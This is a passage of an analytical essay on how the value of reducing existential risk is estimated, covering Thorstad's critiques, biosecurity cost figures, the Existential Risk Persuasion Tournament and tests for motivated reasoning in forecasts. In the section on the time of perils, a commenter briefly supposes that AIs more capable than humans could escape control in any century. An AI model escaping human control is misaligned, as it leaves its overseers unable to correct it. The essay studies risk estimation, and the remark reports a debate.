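Bostrom valued a risk reduction of 10^-8 at a hundred million lives by multiplying it by the 10^16 people who could live in the next billion years. This calculation is correct if the reduction gives humanity an extra 10^-8 chance of surviving all ten million centuries. But humanity would have even a 10^-8 chance of lasting that long only if the risk in every century were below about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad gives 1.6), which is roughly 90,000 times lower than 1 in 6. People alive today can do very little about the risk in the millionth century.

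A real project is more likely to reduce the risk for a few decades. To find out what that is worth, suppose that the risk of extinction is r in every century and that each century humanity survives has the same value, v. Humanity has a chance of 1 − r of surviving the first century, (1 − r)^2 of surviving the first two, and so on. The expected value of the future is

$$v\left[(1-r) + (1-r)^2 + (1-r)^3 + \dots\right] = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

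If somebody removes all of this century's risk, humanity is certain to get one century and then has the same prospects as before, so the expected value becomes

$$v + \frac{v(1-r)}{r} = \frac{v}{r}$$

The gain is v, or one century, whatever r is. With a risk of 1 in 6, the expected future grows from five centuries to six, and with a risk of 1 in 1,000, it grows from 999 to 1,000.

Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* builds on a result from a model of Ord's, in which a project that removes a tenth of this century's risk is worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk is 20 per cent or 0.2 per cent. When the risk is higher, removing a tenth of it is more likely to save humanity this century, but something else is also more likely to kill everyone soon afterwards, and the two effects cancel exactly.

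Reducing this century's risk by a fixed amount is worth less when the risk in every century is higher. Lowering it by one percentage point adds half a century to humanity's expected future if the risk is 2 per cent per century, but only a twentieth of a century if it is 20 per cent. At 20 per cent, and with Bostrom's population of a billion, his reduction of 10^-8 would be worth 50 lives. So a researcher who exaggerates the danger to make her work look important weakens her own case if she exaggerates it for every century.

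The value of reducing risk also depends on how long the reduction lasts, which Muñoz Morán calls its persistence in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*. A law that limits computing power for AI might last five years before a new government repeals it, while a shield against asteroids might work for thousands of years. In the constant-risk model, removing all risk for five years adds five years to the expected future. Even permanently halving a risk of 20 per cent per century only raises the expected future from four centuries to nine.

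Reducing risk is worth more if later centuries are worth more than this one. Suppose the value of a century grows with the square of its number, so that the tenth is worth a hundred times the first. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth about 50,000 times the present century if the risk is 0.2 per cent per century, but only 4.5 times if it is 20 per cent, because humanity is much less likely to survive to the more valuable centuries.

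### If the danger passes

Many people who think existential risk is high today expect it to fall. If the risk is 1 in 6 this century and 1 in 1,000 in every later century, humanity can expect to last 1,000 centuries, including this one, if it survives this century. The 1 in 6 risk reduces the expected future to 5/6 of that, or 833 centuries. A project that removes this century's risk would raise it to 1,000, a gain of 167 centuries.

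This century's risk is the same as before, but the gain is 167 times larger, only because of the assumption that the danger will pass. Anyone who thinks the present risk is high and wants to show that reducing it has enormous value therefore needs the time of perils hypothesis. The table gives the gain in centuries from removing a 1 in 6 risk this century, when the risk stays at 1 in 6 until the danger passes.

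| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 1 century | 5 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 17 | 8.6 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 167 | 81 | 6.2 | 1.0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,667 | 804 | 53 | 1.2 |

Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only for the weekend and a long life will follow, she should put a lot of effort into surviving the weekend. If it lasts all year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does, and might do better to enjoy the time she has.

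Thorstad rejects three arguments for the time of perils: that humanity will become wiser, that richer societies will spend more on safety, and that people will settle other planets. In the comments on Riley Harris's *Summary* (2023) of the paper, Larks objected that Thorstad had left the most important argument, that advanced AI could end the danger, to a footnote. titotal replied that this argument needed its own paper, but later agreed that it deserved more than a footnote.

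In the same discussion, Wei Dai asked what could keep the risk at 10 per cent per century for ever. A civilisation that had finished inventing things could build defences against every known threat and wouldn't have to worry about surprises. Wei Dai put the chance that some threat has no affordable defence at perhaps 20 per cent. Another commenter thought AI might be such a threat, because AIs more capable than humans could escape control in any century.

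A donor who doesn't know whether the risk will fall can average over the possibilities. If she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it falls to 1 in 1,000 per century after this one, and a 90 per cent chance that it stays at 1 in 6, removing this century's risk adds about 18 centuries to humanity's expected future. If she thinks the chance of that fall is only 1 in 1,000, it adds about 1.2 centuries. People can therefore make research look valuable by assuming that safety is near, or pointless by assuming that the danger never ends. Assuming unending danger is also a strong claim, since a constant risk of 1 in 6 per century leaves humanity only a 16 per cent chance of surviving ten centuries.

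### The threats a project leaves alone

Preventing a pandemic doesn't protect anyone from a nuclear war ten years later. Thorstad shows how much this matters with a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the value of biosecurity. They considered spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological extinction by 1 per cent of its current level. If ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years, 10^16 years of life are at stake. One of their three models puts the risk at between 5 and 14 in 100,000 per century. At the higher figure, each year of life costs

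$$\frac{\$2.5 \times 10^{11}}{(1.4 \times 10^{-4}) \times 0.01 \times 10^{16}} \approx \$18$$

and at the lower figure it costs $50.

Thorstad kept these numbers but added a constant risk of extinction from all causes. He then calculated separate costs for a project that cuts biological risk in every century and one that cuts it only in this century.

| Calculation | Total risk 20% per century | Total risk 1% per century |
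|---|---|---|
| Original estimate, no other risks | $18–50 | $18–50 |
| Biological risk cut in every century | $7,100–20,000 | $18–50 |
| Biological risk cut in this century only | $35,000–100,000 | $1,800–5,000 |

All these figures are costs per year of life saved. Thorstad's benchmark is about $100, roughly what the best global health charities spend to save one. Many governments will pay tens of thousands of dollars, so they might still consider risk reduction worth funding at most of the revised estimates, but a donor who could give to those charities instead would not.

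Thorstad reads the original estimate as describing a cut in risk in every century. The formula could equally describe a cut in one century, in a world with no other dangers. On that reading, the whole rise from $18 to $35,000 comes from the other dangers.

In a time of perils where the total risk is 1 in 6 this century and 1 in 1,000 afterwards, a project that cuts biological risk only in this century costs about $180 to $500 per year of life. That is still above the charity benchmark, but about one two-hundredth of the cost under a constant risk of 20 per cent.

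These corrections all keep the assumption that $250 billion would reduce the biological risk by 1 per cent. If it reduced the risk by only 0.1 per cent, every cost in the table would be ten times higher. This assumption can be easy to overlook when the stakes are very large. At $18 per year of life, the project would still look good if it were five times less effective than assumed, so a funder has little reason to ask how the money would reduce the risk. If the cost were $35,000, the funder's decision could depend on the answer.

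This published calculation uses an imaginary budget, so it shows only how the errors could mislead a funder. The evidence that they have done so is anecdotal. For example, one commenter on a reply to Thorstad complained that almost no serious calculation for a longtermist project accounts for these complications, and that the field had once been more diligent.

### How many people there will be

Estimates of the future population often begin with how many people a place could support. MacAskill imagines ten billion people living on Earth at any one time for another 500 million years, which makes 5 × 10^16 lives. Thorstad objects that people in rich countries already have far fewer children than they could feed. Women worldwide now have about 2.3 children on average, and the average in most developed countries has been below two for decades.

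Mike Geruso and Dean Spears, whose projections Thorstad uses, assume that average fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman. Each generation would then be about 83 per cent as large as the one before, so all future generations together would be only about six times as large as the first. They project 20 to 30 billion future births, even if no catastrophe happens. Bostrom's 10^-8 reduction in existential risk would then save at most 300 lives in expectation.

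Thorstad doesn't claim that this projection must be right, and a trend measured over decades is weak evidence about the next million years. But settling space quickly wouldn't remove the problem. In a model of Tarsney's, people spread through space at a tenth of the speed of light, and a project to reduce extinction risk beats a global health project if the later risk is below about 1.3 per cent per century. When Thorstad changes the model so that settlers spend a thousand years filling each planet before moving to the next, that threshold falls to about 0.15 per cent per century.

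### Whether the corrections are large enough

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the reply the commenter was discussing, accepts that these corrections lower the value of reducing risk, but only by a few orders of magnitude. If there is a 10 per cent chance that humanity could ever become almost perfectly safe, and a 10 per cent chance that nothing else kills everyone before then, the value falls a hundredfold. If there is also a 1 per cent chance that people will try to fill the space available to them, it falls another hundredfold, which would reduce an estimate of 10^30 possible lives to 10^26.

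The reply also points out that a civilisation doesn't have to last long to contain a vast amount of value, because it might create huge numbers of happy digital minds within 10,000 years. This is a good objection to the assumption that every century has the same value. If the tenth century from now would be astronomically valuable, a risk of 1 in 6 per century would reduce the chance of anyone reaching it by only a factor of about six.

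Both arguments work only if the probability of an enormous future falls more slowly than its size grows. The reply defends this assumption much as Chappell does, by arguing that any doubt about a model in which the falling probability cancels the growing size leaves some chance of a huge payoff. But the 10 per cent and 1 per cent figures are only illustrations. The reply shows that Thorstad's corrections don't prove that the value of risk reduction is small, but it gives donors no evidence that the value is large.

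*Extinction risk and longtermism*, another reply, argues that even a constant risk might be much lower than Thorstad's examples suggest. The economist Nicholas Stern used 0.1 per cent a year, and Yew-Kwang Ng thought this at least ten times too high. If the two are equally credible, and we take Ng's figure as 0.01 per cent, humanity can expect to last either 1,000 or 10,000 years, an average of 5,500. Reducing this year's risk by a given absolute amount is then worth 5.5 times as much as it would be if Stern were certainly right. But removing all of this century's risk adds one century to humanity's expected future under either figure, so uncertainty about a constant risk doesn't justify the astronomical values by itself.

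### Catastrophes that people survive

Overestimating the value of the future makes every catastrophe short of extinction look unimportant. A 1 in 100 chance of a war that kills a billion people but leaves humanity able to recover has an expected toll of 10 million lives. If 10^16 future lives are at stake, a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction has an expected toll of 10^12 lives. Extinction then looks 100,000 times worse, and funding work on anything else seems like a terrible mistake.

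Thorstad calculates that with a population of ten billion and a total risk of 20 per cent per century, the expected number of future lives is only about 40 billion. If we add the 8 billion people now alive, the extinction threat causes an expected loss of about 5 million lives, half as many as the war. The war now ranks above the extinction threat, although the probability of each is unchanged.

Wars and famines can also shrink later generations. Thorstad cites work by Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden suggesting that such shocks in the coming decades could have an effect on the number of future people within one or two orders of magnitude of extinction's. The biosecurity cost of $18 per year of life also excludes the benefit of preventing survivable pandemics, and a health ministry might reasonably buy the same vaccines for that benefit alone.

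### One threat or several

Even a funder who cares only about extinction has to decide whether to concentrate on one threat. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) works out the best way to divide money between independent threats. Humanity has to survive all of them, so its overall chance is the product of its chances of surviving each one. If it has a 4 per cent chance of surviving one threat and a 40 per cent chance of surviving another, raising the 4 per cent to 9 gives an overall chance of 3.6 per cent, while raising the 40 per cent to 80 gives only 3.2 per cent.

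The best rule is to rank each threat by the chance of surviving it divided by how much that chance would rise if the threat got the whole budget. The threat with the lowest ratio gets money first. Its ratio rises as the chance of surviving it improves, and the next threat starts to get money only when the two ratios are equal.

Elga and colleagues asked people to divide an imaginary $100 million between three threats, and analysed the answers of 2,072 American adults across two experiments. In the first, people spread the money too evenly. On a measure of spread where an equal three-way split scores 1.10, their answers averaged 1.03 and the best answers averaged 0.83. They rightly gave more to threats that money could reduce easily, but they gave too little to the threats that humanity was least likely to survive. The second experiment described the same problems as chances of survival, and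 one version also told people how many times the full budget would multiply each chance. Neither version improved people's answers. The researchers suggest showing people complete budgets instead, each labelled with the total risk it would leave.

Critics accuse existential-risk funders of the opposite error, but the experiments tested neither funders nor policymakers, and they used much larger risks than most real estimates. With realistic numbers, the best allocation under the rule depends mainly on how much the money reduces each risk. Suppose one threat has a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction and another has a 0.1 per cent chance, and $100 million would lower either chance by 0.05 percentage points. All the money should go to the larger threat. But if it would lower the smaller chance by 0.06 points, all of it should go to the smaller threat, even though the larger one is a hundred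 times more likely to cause extinction.

Concentrating all funding on one threat makes sense here because the rule assumes that the last dollar does as much good as the first. Uncertainty about which threat is worst doesn't change this. In the discussion of titotal's simulation, some commenters argued that the optimizer's curse automatically favours diversification, since the biggest threat may be one the funder has ignored. Others pointed out that the highest of several equally reliable estimates with the same prior is still the best bet. If the estimates differ in reliability and shrinking them toward the prior puts another threat first, the funder should concentrate on that one instead.

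Diminishing returns justify spreading money across threats. Suppose that, after shrinkage, one threat is three times as likely as another, and that spending four times as much on either removes only twice as much of its risk. The best split is 90 per cent for the likelier threat and 10 per cent for the other, which removes about 5 per cent more risk than spending everything on the likelier one. If the two threats were equally likely, an even split would remove about 41 per cent more risk than spending everything on one. A small donor can still give everything to one threat, because her money is too little to affect the returns, but she should choose the one where the next dollar reduces risk most, given what others spend.

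One commenter argued that applicants have a strong incentive to produce a high estimate if they know that a funder gives everything to the threat with the highest one. Supporting several good options makes exaggeration less profitable, though it is hard to say how much a funder should diversify for this reason.

### Paying to find out

A speculative threat can deserve research even when it doesn't yet deserve a prevention programme. Suppose a funder can expect to save 1,000 lives by working on a familiar danger. Spending the same money on a speculative threat would save 50,000 lives if the threat is real, which has a 1 per cent chance, and none if it isn't. Working on the speculative threat would therefore save 500 lives in expectation, so the funder should choose the familiar danger.

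Now suppose a study could reveal beforehand whether the threat is real. The funder would switch only if it was, and could expect to save

$$0.01 \times 50{,}000 + 0.99 \times 1{,}000 = 1{,}490$$

lives. The study is therefore worth up to 490 lives, nearly half as much as the whole prevention budget. A commenter on titotal's post used this kind of argument to defend research on AI risk: the more uncertain and promising an area is, the more a good study could change what other people do.

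But the study is valuable only if its result can change the decision. If it has a 1 in 10 chance of giving a clear answer and otherwise reveals nothing, it is worth 49 lives. If the funder would keep paying whatever the result, the study is worth nothing. Someone who defends a research programme on these grounds should be able to name a result that would make her stop supporting it. Otherwise the same uncertainty can justify the programme every year, however little the research finds.

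### What people now alive would justify

Leaving out future people is one way to avoid all three mistakes Thorstad identifies. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* does this for particle colliders. Physicists had calculated that the risk from the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider was at most two in a billion per year, which allowed for up to 120 expected deaths over ten years among the 6 billion people then alive. By this standard, a risk is negligible only if it is far below 1.6 in 10 billion.

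The same method can justify a good deal of public spending. Suppose a government with 340 million citizens will pay up to $10 million to prevent one expected death. A programme that lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 would prevent 3,400 expected deaths among them, so it would be worth up to $34 billion. This estimate doesn't assume that humanity will settle space or that the danger will ever pass.

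The government still needs to know that the programme works, and saving people now alive can't justify every programme. Under the biological risk estimate that gave costs of $18 to $50 per year of life, the $250 billion programme would save between 4,000 and 11,200 of the 8 billion people now alive, at $22 million to $63 million each. The government would reject it unless it also prevented enough ordinary pandemics. A donor who could save a life elsewhere for $5,000 has a spending limit per life 2,000 times lower than the government's, so she could reject many programmes that the government should fund.

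## Testing the estimates: track records, consistency and reanalysis

A donor whose decision depends on an estimated probability of extinction can't check it against a record of past extinctions, but she can look at how the forecasters' other predictions turned out, ask them the same question in different ways, or have someone redo their calculations. Any of these tests could expose a distortion, but each can also give a suspicious result even when nobody's wishes have affected the estimate.

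### The persuasion tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), partly to find out whether people who disagreed about these risks could change each other's minds. From June to October, 169 people went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, pandemics, nuclear war and related subjects. According to a summary Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, participants argued in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win prizes for good ones.

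The table gives median estimates for 2100 from Hadshar's summary and from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and the comments under it. In it, a catastrophe means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction includes any fall in population to below 5,000.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
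| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

The discussion also tested the estimates, because hearing each other's arguments should usually bring the estimates of two honest people with different evidence closer together. People who don't move at all may be defending a conclusion. After four months, neither group had moved the other much. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when the outcome is unlikely to embarrass them. As evidence, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

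But someone would make the same pattern of forecasts if she honestly expected the danger to come from AI far more capable than anything built so far. She might overestimate other people's worry simply because most of her colleagues share it. The sceptics were also as hard to persuade as the people they disagreed with.

The tournament may just have been a poor place to change anyone's mind. In the comments on the institute's announcement, one participant recalled waiting more than a week for feedback from a dozen mostly anonymous users, whose notes often seemed hastily written. About 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. The two groups also had different backgrounds. About 42 per cent of the experts, but only 9 per cent of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruists, who tend to take existential risk seriously.

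### How the short-run forecasts turned out

Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 have now resolved. If people with high estimates of extinction risk had forecast these questions worse than everyone else, that would be a reason to suspect them of alarm, and if people with low estimates had done worse, to suspect them of complacency.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. Skill at short-run forecasting may have nothing to do with judging extinction risk, or the 38 short-run questions may be too few to measure skill. If only a quarter of the variation in people's accuracy scores came from lasting differences in skill, a true correlation of 0.4 between skill and risk estimates would show up as 0.2.

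Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
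| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four outcomes were independent, together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But they mostly reflect a single surprise, that AI improved faster than expected, so multiplying the ratios counts that surprise several times.

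A wish to believe that AI is harmless could explain the superforecasters' mistake, but so could a habit of expecting things to carry on as before. That habit usually works. The individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Expecting rapid change made the experts look better on AI and worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had predicted $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50.

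Mistakes about the speed of AI progress also explain only part of the disagreement about extinction. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can cheaply replace human labour) arrives by 2070. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters who answered raised their median estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 per cent, while AI experts raised theirs from 2 to 6 per cent, which narrowed the gap from about ninefold to sixfold. So even if the benchmark results convinced every superforecaster that such AI is coming, most of the disagreement would probably remain.

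Another reason the resolved questions are a weak test is that the participants agreed more about them. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* notes that forecasts of near-term AI developments varied much less than forecasts of AI risk. If a worried forecaster and a sceptic expect roughly the same events next year, those events can't show which of them is right about the risk. The next set of questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts thought this 9 per cent likely and superforecasters 1 per cent.

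The organisers couldn't pay people for being right on questions that resolve after 2030, so they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other participants' answers. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of risk. The median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088 per cent among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24 per cent among the top fifth of AI experts.

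This would count against the higher estimates if people who are good at predicting others are also good at predicting extinction, but nobody knows whether they are. The top fifth of AI experts was only five people. Superforecasters and experts predicted the experts about equally well, and superforecasters scored better overall because they were better at predicting each other. They are a small group who had spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

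### Whether anyone can validate an extinction forecast

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think these tests can't show that the estimates are reliable. They argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic. She can generalise from similar past events, as an insurer does with car accidents. She can deduce the probability from a reliable theory. Or she can offer her own judgement and point to her track record.

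Estimates of asteroid risk combine the first two methods. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and they use physics to extrapolate to large ones that nobody has seen. Forecasters have no comparable past events or theory for extinction from AI, so they have to rely on judgement. In the tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk at 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave estimates at least a hundred times lower.

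Narayanan and Kapoor don't think track records can settle which group to believe, because exaggerating tiny probabilities barely changes a forecaster's score. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other does so except when it is below 1 per cent, when they report 1 per cent. If the two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts for the first to have a 95 per cent chance of the better logarithmic score, a common measure of accuracy. With the Brier score, another common measure, it would take about a trillion.

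The numbers are so large partly because of the design of the comparison. If both forecasters answered the same questions, luck would affect their scores similarly, and about 100,000 questions would be enough for the logarithmic score. Only about 1,000 of these would concern events with a probability below 1 per cent, so about 1,000 questions would be enough if the test covered only such events.

Gross exaggeration is even easier to detect. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1 per cent chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true probability is one in a million. If she were right, there would be a 95 per cent chance of at least one happening. If none does, she is probably exaggerating. The same test works for a forecaster who gives one in a million to events that happen 1 per cent of the time.

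This test can't show whether someone who is accurate about lightning strikes and rare diseases is also accurate about extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point by imagining a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces that aliens will land within a year. Nobody would believe her, because the two subjects are too different. This is their strongest objection, and adding more questions about ordinary events to the test doesn't answer it.

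They also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, both because worried people are more likely to enter the field and because stating a high probability of doom has become a way to signal commitment. They add that the logarithmic score penalizes underestimates heavily, with an infinite penalty for giving zero to an event that happens, so a forecaster who is unsure between several probabilities does best to report one near the top of her range. But they acknowledge in a footnote that the rule rewards reporting the mean. A funder calculating expected value needs the mean, so for her this isn't a distortion.

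Narayanan and Kapoor don't examine the reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk. They find those reasons less persuasive, and think that people who want to restrict AI development have to justify their probabilities in a way that their opponents don't. A reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident in Narayanan and Kapoor's belief that restrictions are unnecessary or would make things worse. They want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether those policies should also have to help if the risk is high.

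A government doesn't have to publish a probability, but it still has to decide how much inconvenience to accept for the sake of safety, and any decision implies that the risk falls within some range. If one policy would do well at any probability between 0.01 and 10 per cent, the government doesn't need a more precise estimate. Where no such policy exists, refusing to estimate the risk favours whatever the government was already doing.

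Narayanan and Kapoor reissued the essay in 2026 because they thought that talk of the probability of doom was influencing the public and policymakers more than ever, although the methods for estimating it hadn't improved. In a new preface, they write that they don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone and that quantifying forecasts is generally good. But they want policymakers to understand that forecasts of doom, unlike most forecasts, aren't "the result of a validated model or method". Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute on a panel that predicts AI progress.

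### Asking the same person twice

A consistency test checks whether an estimate changes when it shouldn't, or fails to change when it should, so it can be used even when nobody knows the right answer.

To test whether the stake affects the probability, a researcher could give several hundred experts the same evidence about asteroids and ask for the chance that one causes human extinction this century. She would tell a random half that 10^10 people will live in the future if humanity survives the century, and the other half that 10^16 will. The size of the future population doesn't affect the path of an asteroid, so a higher average in the second group would suggest that the stake had influenced the experts' estimates. To test for a motive, she could tell half the experts that a funder will use their answers to decide whether to support their own field.

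As with the experiments on poisonous apples, people might give a higher answer because they are reporting more cautiously, even if their beliefs haven't changed. The researcher could try to distinguish caution from a change in belief by paying for accuracy on similar questions that will soon resolve. The researcher would also have to choose the threat carefully. With AI, an expert told that humanity has a vast future might infer that people will learn to control AI, which is a good reason to lower her estimate.

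Comparing question formats is simpler. The public's median estimate of extinction risk fell several hundred thousandfold when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages and supplied reference events, but confusion about small numbers could explain that drop without any motivated reasoning. It would be stronger evidence of motivated reasoning if people on each side of a dispute, when free to choose a format, tended to pick the one that suited their case. Researchers could also test which of the two changes mattered by asking four groups, one for each combination of percentages or odds, with or without reference events.

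Another check is whether the probabilities of individual threats combine to give the stated total risk. The probabilities in Ord's table roughly do. If the threats are independent, their combined risk is about 18 per cent, compared with his stated total of 1 in 6 (about 17 per cent).

Forecasters in the tournament also estimated total risk separately, so the same comparison is possible. The superforecasters' median estimates of extinction risk by 2100 from AI, nuclear war, engineered pathogens, natural pathogens and other natural causes add up to 0.47 per cent, but their median for the total was 1 per cent. For catastrophes, the parts add up to about 8 per cent and the total was 9.05 per cent. More than half of the extinction risk seems to come from causes outside this list.

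The medians for separate threats don't have to add up to the median for the total, so the superforecasters may not have exaggerated the total or played down the parts. Suppose three people each put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent, one entirely from AI, one entirely from nuclear war and one entirely from a pandemic. The median for each threat is zero and the median for the total is 1 per cent, even though each person's estimates are consistent. The test therefore has to compare each person's total with the same person's parts.

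Even then, a mismatch between the total and its parts could have an innocent explanation. The total may include dangers that nobody has thought of, and some people are careless. One participant recalled forecasts in which an event was more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. Carelessness should produce errors in both directions, so a motive would show up as a pattern in which a group's totals were too high whenever it discussed the need for funding and its parts were too low whenever it discussed a particular product.

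The institute also found that people who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. Their estimates might be less closely related if they judged each threat only on evidence specific to it. Their general outlook may be affecting all three estimates, or they may differ in how they use very small numbers. But the correlation could also be reasonable, because someone who thinks that governments handle emergencies badly should be more worried about every threat.

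### Redoing the calculations

An organisation's estimate of its own impact is easier to recheck than a probability of extinction, because somebody else can repeat the steps behind it. In 2021, Linch Zhang, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, wrote that if the reasoning is motivated, its errors will lean towards the conclusion the organisation prefers, and a deeper review will usually lower the claimed impact. Errors alone don't show that reasoning is motivated, since everybody makes them.

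Zhang quotes a consultant who had assessed a medical device for the company developing it. Rereading the published article about a decade later, the consultant noticed that nearly every choice in it slightly favoured the device. The assessment had felt objective at the time, and the peer reviewers hadn't objected because each choice was reasonable. Ten choices that each raise a result by 10 per cent together multiply it by about 2.6.

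Most of Zhang's own cases come from effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours had taken credit for changing people's plans, but when a researcher from a major funder questioned some of those people in more detail, several said the organisation had played a significantly smaller role. Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, assumed that 5 per cent of donors would stop giving each year. It discounted future donations at 3.5 per cent, while other organisations in the movement used rates of 10 to 20 per cent. On Giving What We Can's assumptions, a pledge of $1,000 a year is worth about $12,000. Raising the discount rate to 10 per cent reduces that to about $6,700.

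He also cites a critique that found most of the errors in Animal Charity Evaluators' calculations made animal charities look better. The Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat, paid for an analysis of lab-grown meat that was much more optimistic than an earlier one from a more sceptical source. Giving Green, which recommends climate charities, quickly won support from effective altruists before a critic found problems in every recommendation he investigated.

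Only one of the cases concerns global catastrophes. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) estimated its own cost-effectiveness, and an outside reviewer got a noticeably lower figure. The reviewer said that the impact still looked large, and that ALLFED attracted this criticism because it was unusually open about its numbers.

Zhang called the argument half-baked and admitted that he had gone looking for evidence in its favour. He claimed only that the cases are what we would expect if motivated reasoning were common, which doesn't show that it is. He had not read the organisations' internal evaluations in detail, and accepted that favourable ones could mean the organisations do good work. A year later, he agreed with critics that he had treated the movement as a single body, when a small core makes most of the important decisions, and that he had looked only at what people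 did, not at what they failed to do.

As one counterexample, a commenter pointed out that the Center for Applied Rationality, which taught techniques for better reasoning, decided that its early courses had little effect and abandoned large parts of them.

### Telling motive from the optimizer's curse

Even if an organisation estimates honestly, the optimizer's curse predicts the same pattern as Zhang, because the organisation funds the projects that look best. To tell the two explanations apart, a reviewer also has to re-examine the projects the organisation rejected.

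Suppose a foundation considers ten projects that would each save 100 lives. Its honest but imperfect analysts estimate 120 lives for five projects and 80 for the other five, and the foundation funds the first five. A perfect review would lower the estimates for the funded projects by 20 and raise those for the rejected projects by 20, so the average change would be zero. If the analysts also added 30 lives to every estimate because they want the foundation's field to look important, the review would lower the estimates for the funded projects from 150 to 100 and those for the rejected projects from 110 to 100, an average fall of 30.

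| What the reviewer checks | Optimizer's curse alone | Analysts inflate everything |
|---|---|---|
| Projects the foundation funded | Estimates fall | Estimates fall further |
| Projects it rejected | Estimates rise | Estimates rise less, or fall |
| Estimates it never used to choose anything | No change on average | Estimates fall |

The last row gives the cleanest test. An estimate that nobody used to make a choice can't be inflated by the curse, so if those estimates also fall, something else is inflating them. Such an estimate might be a foundation's evaluation of a project it inherited, or a figure an analyst calculated out of curiosity. The rejected projects can mislead a reviewer, because analysts who inflate the projects they like and play down the rivals will produce funded estimates that fall and rejected ones that rise, just as the curse does.

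The reviewer can test whether the original analysts favoured certain projects by asking both them and an outside team to estimate the funded projects again from fresh evidence. The foundation didn't use these new estimates to choose projects, so if the curse alone inflated the original figures, both teams' new figures should be lower. If only the outside team's figures are lower, favouritism probably inflated the original analysts' figures.

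Honest analysts could still fail all these tests, because some mistakes nearly always bias estimates in the same direction. An analyst who forgets that someone might have changed careers without her help, or that another disaster might follow the one she prevented, will overestimate the value of her work whatever she hopes to find. The reviewer should check how the analysts treated work they didn't favour. If they made the same omission there, the mistake was probably honest. If they remembered the complication only when it counted against rival work, that looks like motivated reasoning.

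The same tests apply to a company that says its product is safe. Its risk estimate for the design it chose will tend to be too low even if its engineers are honest. But if outsiders also find more danger than the engineers did in designs the company abandoned, the engineers were probably playing down the risk.

### Looking for missing estimates

Reanalysis can't correct an estimate that nobody published. When researchers report only some of their results, the published average can be wrong even if every published calculation is right. Statisticians check for this with a funnel plot, which shows each study's estimate against its precision. Precise studies should cluster near the true value and imprecise ones should scatter widely on both sides, forming a funnel. If points are missing from one side of the wide end, researchers may have withheld those results.

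Suppose the true value of some quantity is 50. One group of studies has a standard error (the typical size of an error due to chance) of 10, and the other has a standard error of 50. If researchers publish only estimates more than two standard errors above zero, they will publish nearly all the precise studies, which average 50. But an imprecise study's estimate has to exceed 100 to be published, and the published ones will average about 126. Less precise studies will therefore seem to find larger effects.

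In *Selective Reporting and the Social Cost of Carbon* (2015), the economist Tomas Havranek and colleagues applied this idea to estimates of the damage from each extra tonne of carbon emissions. They collected 809 estimates from 101 studies and found that researchers were less likely to report an estimate if its margin of error included zero. The evidence was stronger for studies in peer-reviewed journals than for unpublished ones. After correcting for selective reporting, they put the average estimate between $0 and $130 per tonne of carbon.

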